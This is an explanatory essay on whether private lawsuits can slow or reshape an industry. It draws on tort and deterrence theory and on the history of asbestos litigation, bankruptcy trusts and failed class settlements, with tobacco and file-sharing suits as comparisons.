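# Can Private Litigation Slow or Reshape a Frontier Technology Industry?

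## How can a lawsuit change the way an industry behaves?

Private litigation consists of the civil suits that injured people, rights holders, businesses and nonprofits bring against those they hold responsible for a harm. The main alternative is regulation, in which a public agency writes and enforces safety rules, ideally before anyone gets hurt. Lawsuits come after the harm. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as an indirect and decentralised form of control, in which a manufacturer has reason to add a warning because an injured customer may sue, not because an official ordered it. People disagree about whether the threat of being sued can change the course of a fast-growing industry. Much of the evidence comes from three American industries that faced lawsuits on a very large scale.

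Asbestos is a fireproof mineral fibre that American workplaces used widely until the early 1970s. Carroll, Hensler and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* that about 730,000 people had filed claims for asbestos injuries by the end of 2002. Cigarette makers fought off smokers' suits for decades before they settled with the states in 1998. Distributors of peer-to-peer software, which let people copy music from one another's computers, lost several copyright suits in the early 2000s. The three cases are worth comparing because they differ in who sued, on what legal theory, and whether the defendants survived. A pattern that holds for a bankrupt insulation maker, a profitable cigarette company and a defunct software firm might also hold for developers of artificial intelligence, who can face the same kinds of claim.

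Tobacco is weak evidence of what private plaintiffs can do alone, because the decisive suits were government suits, meaning civil suits that a state or its attorney general brings, often on the same legal theories a private plaintiff would use. A state could sue over the medical costs of many thousands of smokers at once, while a smoker could sue only over her own illness. A handful of attorneys general began the suits in 1994 (Hering 2021, *Tobacco*), seeking to recover billions of dollars their states had spent treating smoking-related illness. In 1998, 52 state and territory attorneys general signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest manufacturers, according to NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. The agreement covers 46 states; the other four had already settled separately.

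### The legal claims

Most injury suits rest on tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes a harm the law recognises. State judges developed most of this law case by case, and it remains largely state law, so the rules vary by state.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the result. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses, such as lost revenue, than over bodily injury or damage to property.

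Under strict liability, a defendant is responsible for harm whether or not they were careless. For example, someone who uses explosives pays for the damage they cause, however carefully they prepared.

Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products, mixes strict liability and negligence. The strict form suits cases like a soft-drink bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The bottle departed from its blueprint, and the plaintiff need not show how the factory went wrong. As Sharkey recounts, plaintiffs later sued over products that matched their blueprints, arguing that the design itself was dangerous or that the maker should have warned them. For these claims, most courts went back to something close to negligence. The Harvard economist Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, states that a firm is liable for a design if it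 could have used a safer alternative at reasonable cost. A new technology is likely to draw more complaints about design and warnings than about manufacturing flaws, so its maker should expect most claims to be judged by a standard close to negligence.

Copyright suits against file-sharing companies used another theory, secondary liability, which is liability for helping or inducing someone else to break the law. The companies supplied the means for their users to copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains how far the theory extends. In 1984 the Supreme Court protected the maker of a video recorder because the machine had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company, because Grokster had actively encouraged copying. In March 2026 the Court limited contributory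 infringement, one of the two main branches of secondary liability, to companies that induce infringement or whose service is tailored to it. That ruling threw out a $1 billion verdict against the internet provider Cox, which had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were copying music.

Verdicts can reach that size because copyright law provides statutory damages, which a plaintiff can claim without proving actual loss. They range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

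Two further terms describe suits with many victims. In a class action, one named plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone in a similar position, and the others take no direct part. Lewis and Freeman (2018), in *Class Action Lawsuits*, give the standard reason for allowing this. If a company wrongly takes $30 from each of a million customers, nobody will sue alone, because a single case costs far more than $30 to bring. Together the claims are worth $30 million, so a lawyer will take the case. A mass tort is a large number of injury claims over the same product or conduct. Each claimant may have lost enough to justify a suit, but lawyers and courts still tend to handle the claims in bulk. Carroll and colleagues found that most asbestos cases ended in a flat fee negotiated by attorneys, and that courts grouped many of those that went to trial with as many as 100 others.

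### How a suit reaches a company

The most obvious way a lawsuit changes an industry's behavior is through damages. A losing defendant pays for medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering, and in egregious cases also pays punitive damages. A company that expects these payments faces a higher cost per unit, so it charges more and sells less. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the size of this effect depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the price includes the cost of the harm the product does. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its price excludes their cost and customers buy too much of a dangerous product.

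Legal costs add to what defendants pay. Carroll and colleagues calculated that claimants received 42 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos litigation through 2002. Another 31 cents went to defence costs, and the remaining 27 cents went to the plaintiffs' lawyers and related expenses.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can change a company's behaviour without affecting prices. It binds the company immediately, regardless of its wealth, and a firm with a single product may not survive one. Defendants sometimes accept similar restrictions in a settlement. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the cigarette makers gave up cartoons in their advertising, branded merchandise and sponsorship of team sports. NAAG notes that some of these contractual terms go beyond what federal regulators have the authority to impose, and that the companies cannot raise constitutional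 defences against them.

Lawsuits can also change an industry through discovery, the stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. Internal memos that come out this way can turn the public against a company and help later plaintiffs, which can hurt it more than the original case. Sharkey treats this as part of a wider "information-forcing" role of product liability, and uses prescription drugs as the example. Some side effects appear only after a drug reaches a much larger and more varied population than the one in its trials. The manufacturer is better placed to notice them than a regulator watching about 11,000 drugs, and the threat of a suit for failure to warn gives the manufacturer a reason to keep looking and to report what it finds.

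Shavell points out in his 2002 work that the threat of a lawsuit can perversely discourage research into a danger, because early research can become evidence that the company had a chance to fix it. A company may decide not to begin the research if it thinks a court would otherwise never learn of that chance.

Much of the pressure on an industry comes before any verdict. Investors who foresee large awards pay less for a company's shares, and insurers raise their premiums or exclude the risk. Insurers can also get clients to take precautions, under conditions that *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out. If an insurer can cheaply check a precaution, such as installing a safety device, it will tie the premium to that precaution and the client will take proper care. If it cannot, as with the quality of an electric utility's training for nuclear plant operators, insurance makes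 the client less careful, because the insurer will pay for the accident.

Lawsuits can also stop deterring companies when they spread too widely. By 2002, plaintiffs had named at least 8,400 defendants in asbestos claims, many with little connection to the asbestos business. Carroll and colleagues warn that if executives come to believe that being sued has little to do with their behavior, they have no reason to change it.

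Lawsuits also put pressure on legislators. In *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, Engstrom and Rabin (2021) compare the tobacco suits with the later ones over prescription opioids and conclude that tort litigation complements regulation and can spur it under certain conditions. But defendants lobby too, and may ask for a liability shield (a statute that bars or caps lawsuits against an industry) or for preemption, where federal law displaces state law, including the right to sue under it. Such relief can be hard to win. By 2005, members of Congress had introduced at least 15 bills to reform asbestos litigation, and none had become law.

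### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economic theory of deterrence is about when the prospect of paying damages leads a company to take the right amount of care. In Shavell's basic model, a company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best *x* for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. That is usually less than the maximum possible care, because beyond some point another dollar spent on care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

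Suppose a precaution costs $8 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million harm from 10% to 2%. Expected harm falls from $20 million to $4 million, a saving of $16 million, so the precaution is worth taking. Under strict liability, a company that expects to pay for every harm it causes faces the same costs and savings, so it takes the precaution out of self-interest, even if no regulator knows that the precaution exists.

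If the company instead has only $50 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that, whatever the court awards. Its expected loss is $5 million without the precaution and $1 million with it. The precaution would therefore save the company $4 million but cost $8 million, so the company will not take it. This is the judgment-proof problem, in which damages beyond what a company can pay do not deter it.

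A company with ample assets may also decline the precaution if it expects only 40% of its victims to recover anything, perhaps because the rest will never trace their injuries to its product or will find a suit too expensive. It then expects to pay $80 million for a $200 million harm, so the precaution would save it only $6.4 million.

| Company | Payment if the harm happens | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Takes the $8 million precaution? |
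|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for every harm | $200 million | $20 million | $4 million | $16 million | Yes |
| Has only $50 million in assets | $50 million | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | No |
| Expects 40% of victims to recover | $80 million | $8 million | $1.6 million | $6.4 million | No |

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call a defendant's escape from suit the "disappearing defendant" problem and object that earlier writers did not distinguish its effects on incentives from those of the judgment-proof problem. The two problems need different remedies. Where only some victims recover, Shavell's 2005 survey shows that a court can restore the incentive by raising damages in proportion. If 40% recover, each award would have to be two and a half times the loss. Raising damages does not add to the incentive of a company with only $50 million,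 because it would lose the same $50 million whether the judgment was $200 million or $500 million.

Negligence gives a company a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, because taking due care removes its liability instead of only making liability less likely. Suppose a court would treat the $8 million precaution as due care. The company whose victims recover 40% of the time would save the $8 million it expected to pay, and so break even. The company with $50 million in assets would save only $5 million and would still decline the precaution. It would need $80 million in assets to break even, compared with roughly $100 million under strict liability.

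However, the court has to know what due care was. Shavell thinks judges are especially prone to error over research and product design, where they must work out after the fact what an investigation would have cost and how likely it was to succeed. Such errors can also lead companies to take too much care. In one of his numerical examples, courts misjudge the level of care by one step about a third of the time in each direction, and a company responds by spending 5 on precautions when 3 would have been best. He suggests that this kind of uncertainty may matter for firms using new technology.

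Large companies can be judgment-proof as well. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear plant owner who could add an extra concrete shell around the reactor core. The shell would matter only in a catastrophe, which would do far more damage than the owner could pay for. Liability therefore gives the owner good reason to prevent small accidents but very little reason to buy the shell. For the same reason, a utility with assets of $100 million may build a plant that could cause billions in losses.

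These weaknesses are part of the case for regulation. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. Regulation has its own weakness, because regulators lack knowledge of the risks they regulate. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that it is generally best to use both together. Governments often do, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of the two changed an industry.

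### What would have happened anyway

Lawsuits might change an industry's structure (who competes and on what terms), its pace (how fast the technology develops and spreads), or its safety behaviour (what precautions firms take). The deterrence model deals directly with safety behaviour and indirectly with pace, through the amount of a product that firms sell. It explains little about structure because it assumes that all firms are identical. One of these outcomes can change without the others. For example, a bankruptcy can transfer a company to new owners without altering what it makes, and a settlement can restrict advertising while the same companies continue to lead the market.

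A decline that follows lawsuits does not show that the lawsuits caused it. NAAG credits the Master Settlement Agreement with a "profound effect" on smoking. It reports that American cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. The student figure starts near its peak. Over the same two decades, states raised cigarette taxes, many cities banned smoking indoors, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. The settlement raised the price of cigarettes, so it probably caused some of the decline, but comparing two dates cannot show how much.

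Market forces and regulation reduce product risk even without lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) consider both in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* before turning to what liability adds. The effects of scientific discovery are harder to separate from those of litigation. A study linking a product to cancer gives plaintiffs evidence, but it also frightens customers and prompts regulators to act, so sales would fall after the first suits even if the suits had no effect.

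Shavell's definition of causation in accident cases suggests a way to judge how much lawsuits change an industry. Under this definition, an action causes a loss only relative to an alternative action, and the loss is the harm that happened minus the harm that would have happened under the alternative. Similarly, the effect of lawsuits on an industry is the difference between how it behaved and how it would have behaved with the same science, customers and regulators but no lawsuits.

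Nobody can observe how an industry would have behaved without lawsuits, so the evidence for their effect has to be indirect. One kind of evidence is timing. Asbestos claims surged in the 1990s, long after asbestos use peaked, so the surge cannot explain the first fall in use, although the earliest suits might. Another kind is comparison with a country that had the same science but few lawsuits. The most persuasive evidence is a traceable link between a lawsuit and a change in the industry, such as when an injunction closed a service on a known date or manufacturers raised prices to pay for a settlement.

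The effects of lawsuits on an industry are hard to measure. If documents from discovery persuaded a legislature to act, the statute's effects are partly due to the lawsuits. An industry that keeps growing while plaintiffs sue it may still be growing more slowly than it otherwise would, and sales figures don't show the products that companies abandoned for fear of liability.

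## Did lawsuits end the use of asbestos in the United States?

American consumption of asbestos fell from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 50 tonnes in 2025. A federal appeals court opened the way in 1973 for injured workers to sue the makers of asbestos products, and hundreds of thousands later did. These lawsuits are one possible cause of the decline, but federal agencies began to regulate asbestos in the same few years, doctors had recently published alarming studies, and consumption also fell in countries where victims relied much less on the courts.

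### What the manufacturers knew

Doctors understood that asbestos dust was dangerous long before anyone won a large lawsuit over it. Inhaled asbestos fibres cause asbestosis, a chronic lung disease that can disable or kill. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, Judge Wisdom (1973) traced the medical record back to a 1924 English case of a worker who had woven asbestos textiles for twenty years. Reports of the disease among American insulation workers date from 1934, and by the mid-1930s doctors widely recognised the hazard. In 1938 the US Public Health Service documented a significant risk in asbestos textile factories and urged precautions.

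The long delay between exposure and disease made the danger to insulation workers easier to dispute. A 1945 study of insulators in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years or more to show. In 1965 the physician Irving Selikoff and his colleagues published their examination of 1,522 members of an insulators' union in the New York area. Almost half showed signs of asbestosis, as did over 90% of those with more than forty years in the trade.

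Carroll and colleagues' full monograph, which the research institute RAND published in 2005, reports that disease usually appears 20 to 40 years after first exposure to asbestos. It also reports that managers at some manufacturers knew of the risks but did not warn or protect their employees. In the 1950s, some manufacturers lobbied against stricter limits on workplace exposure.

Consumption kept rising throughout this period. Virta calculated in *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* that the United States used about 31.5 million tonnes of asbestos between 1900 and 2003, about half of it after 1960. Medical knowledge alone had not reduced use, at least while it stayed mostly in medical journals and company files.

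### Borel v. Fibreboard

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He testified that at the end of a day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls", and that he and his fellow workers believed the dust dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in January 1969, and that October he sued eleven insulation manufacturers. A year after the diagnosis, doctors removed his right lung and found mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year or two of diagnosis. Borel died before the trial, and his widow continued the case.

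Borel sued the manufacturers because workers' compensation laws generally stopped workers from suing their employers. *Courts as Policymakers* describes the decision in his favour as creating a new way to seek compensation for workplace exposure, by suing the companies that supplied the asbestos.

Six manufacturers were still defendants at the end of the trial. The jury found four of them negligent, but it found that Borel had been careless too, and the companies argued that this should defeat his claim. Carelessness alone did not defeat a claim of strict liability. As Wisdom read Texas law, it mattered under that theory only if a worker had knowingly and unreasonably accepted the danger. The jury held all six companies strictly liable, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

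Judge Wisdom accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to justify selling it despite the risk. But he ruled that it was still "unreasonably dangerous" without an adequate warning, because a worker has the right to decide whether to take that risk. He relied on an earlier case in which the maker of a polio vaccine had to warn people of a one-in-a-million chance that the vaccine would give them polio.

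The companies replied that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators before about 1968. Wisdom answered that the law holds a manufacturer to an expert's knowledge and requires it to keep up with the science and test its product. The evidence indicated that none of the companies had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who installed it. One of their own expert witnesses agreed that it was already common knowledge in the 1930s that asbestos dust caused asbestosis. The companies also could not leave the warning to the contractors who bought the insulation, because a warning had to be designed to reach the workers.

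Causation was harder to prove, because Borel had breathed dust from many brands over 33 years and no doctor could say which fibres had made him ill. Wisdom reasoned that the damage is cumulative, so a jury could find that each company had caused some of it. Under Texas law, companies that together cause an injury that can't be divided among them are jointly and severally liable, so the plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one of them. The jury set total damages at $79,436. Four companies that settled before trial had paid $20,902 of this, and the six defendants owed the rest.

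*Borel* required companies to warn about the dangers of asbestos but did not require them to stop selling it. A manufacturer could try to limit its liability for future sales by labelling its products, and leaving the business would not protect it from claims over past sales. The ruling therefore gave manufacturers a weaker reason to abandon asbestos than the later scale of the litigation might suggest.

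Asbestos litigation took years to reach that scale. According to RAND, few lawyers would take asbestos cases in the 1970s because each one needed expensive scientific evidence and the defendants were large companies that fought hard. In the first successful cases, plaintiffs' lawyers produced evidence that several major manufacturers had known of the danger in the 1930s and concealed it from their employees. By the mid-1980s, law firms had found a cheaper method. They organised mass medical screenings at or near workplaces, filed hundreds of claims together, and negotiated one settlement for the whole group.

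Carroll and colleagues counted about 730,000 claims through 2002, which had cost 8,400 defendants and their insurers about $70 billion. Claimants received 42 percent of that money, about $30 billion, or roughly $41,000 each on average. People with cancer typically received far more than people with no symptoms.

### The timing of the decline

The table shows American asbestos consumption alongside the main events. Its figures come from the US Geological Survey, the federal agency that tracks the use of minerals. The figures for 1950 and 1973 are from Flanagan (2021), *Asbestos*; those for 1976 to 2002 are from Matos and Virta (2005), *Asbestos End-Use Statistics*; and those for 2024 and 2025 are from Flanagan (2026), *Asbestos*.

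| Year | Consumption (tonnes) | Share of peak | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 660,000 | 82% | Some manufacturers lobby against stricter exposure limits during the decade |
| 1973 | 803,000 | 100% | *Borel* ruling; first American ban on asbestos products |
| 1976 | 659,000 | 82% | Use recovers after a recession |
| 1980 | 359,000 | 45% | Use in building products drops sharply |
| 1982 | 247,000 | 31% | Manville, the leading defendant, files for bankruptcy |
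| 1989 | 55,300 | 7% | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bans most asbestos products |
| 1991 | 34,800 | 4% | Appeals court overturns most of the ban |
| 2002 | 6,850 | 0.9% | Last American asbestos mine closes; claimants reach about 730,000 |
| 2024 | 115 | 0.01% | EPA bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type still in use |
| 2025 | 50 | under 0.01% | |

Lawsuits are a poor explanation for the first drop in asbestos use. Consumption fell by 31% between 1973 and 1975, when the leading ruling, *Borel*, had cost six companies less than $60,000 in total. The country was also in a deep recession, and use partly recovered in 1976. *Borel* concerned insulation, which made up only 6% of American asbestos use in 1972, compared with 31% for vinyl flooring and 27% for cement pipe.

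Regulators were more visible at that point. The Occupational Safety and Health Act took effect in 1970, and federal limits on workplace exposure followed. In May 1974, Myers (1974), speaking for the asbestos supplier Union Carbide, complained of distorted press coverage and said that asbestos had received a great deal of publicity, especially after the workplace safety agency named it a "target health hazard" and the EPA listed it as a hazardous air pollutant. A supplier had its own reasons to blame officials and journalists, but the remark is direct evidence of what worried the industry about eight months after *Borel*.

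The fall from 1979 to 1980 is more plausibly an effect of litigation. Consumption dropped by 36% in one year, after plaintiffs' lawyers had won several more victories. But Matos and Virta show use in cement pipe falling from 96,000 to 42,000 tonnes, in flooring from 125,000 to 70,000, and in roofing from 58,000 to 24,000, while use in brakes and other friction products rose slightly, from 48,000 to 52,000. American housebuilding slumped in 1980, which would produce the same pattern. A general fear of lawsuits should have reduced use in brakes as well, unless manufacturers had no good substitute for asbestos in them.

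The slump cannot explain why demand never came back. The economy was growing strongly by 1984, yet the country used only 226,000 tonnes of asbestos that year, and 120,000 in 1986. Builders and manufacturers had switched permanently to other materials. Liability, tighter regulation and cheaper substitutes could each account for that, and the consumption figures cannot show which was responsible.

Asbestos consumption was already 93% below its peak when the EPA issued its ban in 1989. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had decided *Borel*, overturned most of the ban, leaving in place a prohibition on new uses and on certain products. If the ban had been holding consumption down, manufacturers should have bought more asbestos after the ruling. Instead, they bought less each year, down to 26,800 tonnes in 1994, so the main pressure on them must have come from something other than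 the restrictions the court overturned.

The EPA tried again in March 2024, under a chemical safety law that Congress had strengthened in 2016. By then the chlorine industry was the only American user of raw asbestos, which some of its plants need for filters. The new rule ended raw asbestos imports in 2024. It gives most of the remaining plants until 2029 to change their equipment, and the last of them until 2036. Chemical industry associations argued in court that the rule went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough.

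On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all of these challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that none of the challengers had shown standing, the concrete injury needed to sue. The industry associations had not properly identified the members that the rule would harm, and the union had not named a single exposed worker. The court did not consider whether the rule was lawful, and another Fifth Circuit panel had recently struck down a similar EPA rule. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that the EPA had dropped its own reconsideration of the rule in July 2025, and that the rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings. The ban stands, but it applies to an industry that had almost stopped using asbestos before the EPA wrote the rule.

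### Liability, regulation and substitutes

The Geological Survey's explanations always list liability alongside other causes. Matos and Virta attribute the downturn after 1976 to regulation and concern about health, and add that public opposition and liability "spurred the quest for alternatives". In 2021 Flanagan dated the contraction to the early 1970s, when the first product bans took effect in the United States and abroad. His 2026 report says that "health and liability issues" led other materials and new technology to displace asbestos. These are informed judgements by specialists in the asbestos market, none of whom estimates how much each cause contributed.

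Comparison with other countries offers only partial evidence about the United States, but it shows that a country could give up asbestos without mass litigation. *Asbestos Economic Assessment of Bans and Declining Production and Consumption* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2017), a study for the World Health Organization's European office, found that consumption in most countries grew steadily to a peak and then declined steadily, although the dates differed. In 1972, a year before *Borel*, Denmark became the first country to ban some uses of asbestos. By 2013, 67 countries had a partial or complete ban.

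It is less clear that the bans caused the decline elsewhere. Allen and colleagues found that bans often came after a large drop in use. In South Africa, for example, falling demand had ended asbestos mining by 2001, before a proposed ban could take effect. Companies may have cut their use because they expected a ban, or governments may have found a ban easier to pass once few companies still needed asbestos. Allen and colleagues could not tell which from their data. However, they cite earlier research that found countries with bans reduced their use faster than countries without them.

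The United States almost stopped using asbestos without a general ban, which is unusual. In 2003 it used 4,650 tonnes, 99% less than in 1980, while world consumption fell by 55% over the same period. This comparison exaggerates how exceptional the American decline was, because the world total includes many poorer countries that were still building with asbestos cement. Still, some other pressure reduced American use as bans did in much of Europe. American companies faced far more liability than companies elsewhere, so liability was plausibly part of that pressure. Workplace limits were another part, because they made asbestos more expensive to handle.

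The long delay before asbestos causes disease is the main reason to doubt that liability was mostly responsible for ending its use. The economist Michelle White, quoted in Econlib (2004), argues that neither liability nor regulation works well for a product like asbestos. Managers discount the distant future heavily, so they may accept a ruinous cost decades away in return for 20 years of profit. At a 10% annual discount rate, a $100 million judgment 30 years away is equivalent to only $5.7 million today.

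White's argument fits the 1940s and 1950s better than the 1980s. By the 1980s, manufacturers were paying for what they had sold decades earlier, and they and their insurers could see what current sales might eventually cost. Lawsuits also made old company documents public, and *Courts as Policymakers* credits this with revealing the true nature of the problem. Most likely, lawsuits helped make the decline in asbestos use permanent from the late 1970s on, including after the federal ban failed, but did not start it.

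### Did the suits reach the right companies?

RAND treats the responsibility of the main defendants through the 1980s as indisputable. As many of those companies went bankrupt, lawyers pursued others, and by 2002 they had sued at least one company in 75 of the 83 industries in the federal classification. Some of the newer defendants had played only a small part in exposing people to asbestos, and suing such companies may do little to deter carelessness, as the first section explained.

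That failure probably had little effect on asbestos use. Consumption had fallen to 5% of its peak by 1990, so little use remained to deter when plaintiffs began suing a wider range of companies. The greater risk is that companies will be less careful with the next hazardous material, if executives have concluded that careful firms get sued as readily as careless ones. RAND bases this argument on deterrence theory and does not measure whether executives reached that conclusion. Some of the later defendants, however, had bought companies that were clearly responsible. Suing them gives future buyers a reason to investigate what a company has sold before they acquire it.

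The political scientist Jeb Barnes defends the litigation on different grounds in his paper *In Defense of Asbestos Tort Litigation* (2009). He finds it reasonable, and in some ways exemplary, given the limits on what other institutions know and can achieve politically. He objects that the standard view ignores those limits. In that view, judges should take on a complex problem only when a court can handle it better than a legislature, an agency or a private contract could, so using individual injury suits to deal with a national health disaster looks like a terrible mistake.

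The history of asbestos supports much of this. Manufacturers withheld information that regulators needed, a court overturned the EPA's ban, and Congress never agreed on a compensation fund. American workers did not have the ideal agency that would have done better than the courts. Barnes's case is weaker if the lawsuits helped to block the alternatives. According to USC Dornsife's *What Lies Beneath the Asbestos Crisis*, his later book *Dust-Up* argues that court developments shape what the affected groups want from Congress.

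RAND and Barnes could both be right, since a system can be the best one available and still be poorly targeted. Either way, litigation was slow. American industry used about 5.2 million tonnes of asbestos from 1975 to 2003, including 3 million in the first five years, while lawyers were still working out how to bring the cases. Many people exposed in those years could expect to fall ill decades later, when a lawsuit could compensate them but not prevent the illness.

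## How did companies use bankruptcy to limit what they paid?

Many companies that had once sold asbestos would have been profitable without the lawsuits. They limited the cost mainly by filing for Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. A company does not have to be insolvent to file. Most creditors in the asbestos cases were people with injury claims, whereas creditors in an ordinary case are mostly banks and suppliers. Many other people had breathed the dust but would not fall ill for decades.

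Filing for bankruptcy immediately stops every lawsuit against the company, under a rule called the automatic stay. *The Impact of Asbestos Liabilities on Workers in Bankrupt Firms* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002) notes that the company can often get a court order that temporarily protects its parent and sister companies as well. A reorganisation often takes more than five years, so the company can put off paying claims for years.

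The court then needs an estimate of what the company owes, including to people who have not yet sued. Experts forecast how many people will fall ill each year, what share of them will claim, and how much each claim would settle for. They multiply these figures and discount the result to today's value. Claimants, lenders and shareholders argue over the estimate because it determines how much of the company each group gets.

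Next, the company proposes a plan that creates a settlement trust, a fund that takes over all present and future claims. White explains in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts* that the money comes mainly from the reorganised company's future profits and from its insurers, who pay in return for a release from the same claims. The trust usually cannot pay in full, so it pays every claimant the same percentage of their claim. A trust with $2 billion in assets and $20 billion in expected claims could pay 10 cents on the dollar, or only 5 cents if expected claims doubled.

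Finally, the court issues a channeling injunction, which requires all claimants, including those who fall ill later, to apply to the trust instead of suing the company. The company leaves bankruptcy with its factories and staff but without its asbestos liability.

### Johns-Manville

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for Chapter 11 in August 1982. It employed about 27,000 people and had a net worth of roughly $1.1 billion, so by ordinary accounting it was solvent. But it faced more than 16,500 lawsuits, with over 400 new ones each month, and forecasts of the eventual number of claimants ranged from 50,000 to 200,000. Claimants and other creditors asked the bankruptcy court to dismiss the case. The court refused because the law did not require a company to run out of money before filing.

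The plan took effect in 1988, six years after the filing. It gave the trust half of Manville's common stock and the right to raise its holding to 80%, along with company bonds, insurance money and a claim on future profits. The old shareholders kept only a small part of the company. Other investors in hazardous products could see that a company might survive its lawsuits while its owners lost most of their stake.

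The trust at first paid claims in full but ran short of cash within about two years. Federal judges halted the payments and had the terms rewritten. Lederer (2005) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the revised plan paid 10% of a claim's value until 2000, and that the trust cut this to 5% in 2001 because so many new claims had arrived. By September 2005 it had received over 690,000 claims, more than three times the highest forecast from 1982. Its original funding of about $2.2 billion comes to roughly $3,200 for each of those claims.

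Manville recovered, having switched from asbestos to fibreglass insulation and roofing. In 2001 Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, bought it for about $2 billion, most of which went to the trust, its main shareholder. The bankruptcy led to two changes of ownership, but the company stayed in the insulation market.

### Section 524(g)

Manville's injunction bound people who were not yet ill, and nobody could be sure that a bankruptcy court had the power to do that. Investors who doubted it would pay less for Manville's shares, on which the trust depended. In 1994 Congress addressed the problem by adding section 524(g) to the Bankruptcy Code. The section follows the Manville model but applies only to asbestos. According to *The Mass Tort Claimants Bargain* (2024), it is the only part of the Code written expressly for mass torts.

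*Chapter 15 Mass Torts and Environmental Trusts* lists findings that a court must make before it issues the injunction. The court must find that the company is likely to face substantial future claims whose number, amount and timing nobody can determine, and that lawsuits outside the plan would threaten the plan's aim of treating present and future claimants fairly. At least 75% of the asbestos claimants who vote must approve. The court must also appoint a representative for future claimants, and the trust must have a right to a majority of the company's voting shares. Courthouse News reported that an appeals court found one plan defective because the trust would have held only 40% of the reorganised business.

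By 2011 companies had set up 60 asbestos trusts with about $37 billion in total assets, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. A table from 2013 in the records of the Pennsylvania General Assembly gives a sample of what they paid for mesothelioma:

| Trust | Scheduled value of claim | Share paid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | $110,000 | 20% | $22,000 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | $90,000 | 7.5% | $6,750 |
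| Burns & Roe | $60,000 | 25% | $15,000 |
| Fibreboard | $135,000 | 7.6% | $10,260 |
| Kaiser | $70,000 | 35% | $24,500 |
| Manville | $350,000 | 7.5% | $26,250 |
| Owens Corning | $215,000 | 8.8% | $18,920 |
| USG | $155,000 | 20% | $31,000 |
| All eight | $1,185,000 | 13% | $154,680 |

A worker who could prove exposure to all eight companies' products would have collected about $155,000. White calculated that mesothelioma claims tried between 1987 and 2002 were worth $2.34 million on average, allowing for the chance of losing. Most claimants settled for much less.

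White objects mainly to section 524(g)'s voting rule. Future claimants have no vote, so a plan can win approval by paying present claimants too much. Many present claimants had no symptoms and had reason to accept even a small payment. The seriously ill were too few to block a plan that underpaid them. A company planning to file could even benefit from encouraging claims by healthy people, who would later vote for its plan.

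### Why class settlements failed

In the 1990s several defendants tried to get the same protection without going bankrupt. Twenty asbestos producers negotiated a class settlement that would have bound almost everyone exposed to their products who had not yet sued, including people who were still healthy. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). The Court found that the class members had too little in common, since they had worked with different products for different periods, had different diseases or none, and were subject to different states' laws. Their interests also conflicted. A person dying of cancer wants a large payment now, while a healthy person wants a fund that will still have money in thirty years, and the same representatives had bargained for both. The Court also doubted that any public notice could fairly warn people who did not know they had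 been exposed.

Fibreboard, one of the companies that Clarence Borel had sued, tried to settle through a class action that members could not leave. Courts allow this when a fund is too small to pay everyone with a claim on it. The settlement offered about $1.5 billion, nearly all of it from insurers, and Fibreboard would have kept almost its entire net worth. In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), the Supreme Court objected that the parties had agreed on the size of the fund without proving that no more money was available. The Court also found that the deal left out many claimants and, as in *Amchem*, lumped together people with conflicting interests.

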